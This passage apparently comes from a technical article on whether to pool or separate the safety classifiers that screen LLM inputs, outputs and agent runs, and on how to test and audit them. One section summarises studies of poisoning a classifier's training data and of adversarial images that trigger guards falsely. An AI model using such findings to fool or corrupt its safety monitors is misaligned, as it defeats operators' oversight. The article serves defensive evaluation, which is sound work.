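Speed may matter more than price. Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* reports that the smallest version cuts latency and computing cost by 75% compared with larger models. Artificial Analysis notes that an input check can run alongside the main model, while an output check may force the operator to hold back text until the check finishes. OpenAI's moderation can return scores for the input and the output with the main model's answer, without a separate request. But when a reply is streamed, the scores arrive only after the whole reply is ready,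 so they can't stop harmful text partway through.

### Updates, rare formats and audits

An update to a pooled classifier can change its behavior in every format. Llama Guard 4 replaced two earlier models, one for text and one for images. Its recall was higher than theirs by 4 points on English text, 10 on single images and 20 on multiple images, but 2 points lower on text in other languages. Its false positive rates were up to 3 points lower. These differences can't be attributed to pooling alone, because Meta also changed the base model and added training data. Part of the gain on multiple images came from the older model receiving only the last image.

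An update can make old thresholds wrong even if it improves detection. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns developers that rules based on the model's scores may need recalibration. With a pooled classifier, developers have to check the threshold for every format after each upgrade.

Suppose an operator has five formats and each needs new training data four times a year. Separate classifiers would need 20 updates and 20 format tests a year. A pooled classifier would need all five formats tested after each of the 20 updates, or 100 tests. Combining the changes into four releases a year would reduce this to 20 tests, but an urgent fix for one format would then have to wait for the next release or trigger tests of all five formats. Separate classifiers also let the operator undo a bad update in one format without losing improvements in the others.

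Pooling can help more when a format has little data of its own. But if the training data has the same mix of formats as the invented service's traffic, only 1% of it will be trajectories, and the classifier can do badly on them without raising its average loss much. The operator can give trajectories more weight, as Meta did for images by using roughly one example with images for every three text-only examples.

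Synthetic data can fill gaps in either design. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* reports that 69,000 synthetic examples raised an earlier model's average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. Those examples covered a category of harm, not an input format, so the benefit for agent runs could be quite different.

An auditor of a pooled classifier has one model and one version history to examine, but the logs need to record each item's format. Without the format, nobody could find the 19% false positive rate in the first example. Separate classifiers produce figures for each format automatically, but the auditor also has to check that the router sent each item to the right classifier. In both cases, the logs should include the score, threshold and model version, so the operator can tell whether a change came from the traffic or from an update.

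### Attacks on the classifier itself

Two studies give some evidence on whether such attacks carry over to other formats or other guards. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that corrupted training data could make a shared classifier flag nearly all safe items in one format but usually few in others. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that images made to trigger one guard rarely triggered guards with different image encoders.

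Both findings concern false alarms on safe content, so they don't show whether a wording that gets a harmful prompt past a classifier also works in a tool output.

The first finding is another reason to monitor each format separately. If the false positive rate on trajectories in the invented service rose from 1% to 100%, the overall rate would rise only from 1% to about 2%. The second finding suggests that guards with different encoders are less likely to fail together, but Shi and colleagues did not test separate guards that share an encoder.

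### A test procedure

An operator can compare the two designs on its own data in four steps.

1. Fill in a table of scores by format, using the same base model and the same examples of each format for the pooled and single-format classifiers. Report AUC and recall at a fixed false positive rate instead of F1. Three training runs per classifier give a rough idea of the noise. The test sets also need to be large enough. With 400 attacks in a format and recall near 80%, the margin of error is about 4 points either way.

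2. Leave one format out of the pool at a time and test on it. For five formats, the first two steps require 11 classifiers, or 33 training runs with three of each. As a control, remove the same number of examples at random from the whole pool. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, a supplier's evaluation of its own attack detector, leave out one of 16 datasets at a time. That tests new sources, but a test of a new format has to leave out every dataset in that format.

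3. Add matched harmless cases in each format. For tool outputs, these are clean twins and harmless look-alikes, and for trajectories, runs in which the agent refuses. Goehausen and Sousa also check whether scores rise with text length, both overall and within each dataset, because opposite biases in two datasets can cancel out in the total. The same check is worth doing within each format.

4. Check the threshold in each format. Choose one threshold for all the data and measure the false positive rate on recent safe items from each format. Then find the threshold that would give the target rate in each format, and test it on items that played no part in choosing it. Goehausen and Sousa make a similar comparison between datasets at a 1% false positive rate. Their data has only about 3,300 safe items in total (calculated from their figures), so a 1% rate corresponds to about 33 false alarms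 across all the datasets, too few to set a reliable threshold for each. The thresholds they chose in five parts of the data ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, although F1 varied by only 0.2 points. A stable F1 is therefore not enough to show that a threshold is stable, and the operator should repeat this step after every update to the classifier and whenever a new tool or kind of agent starts sending it traffic.
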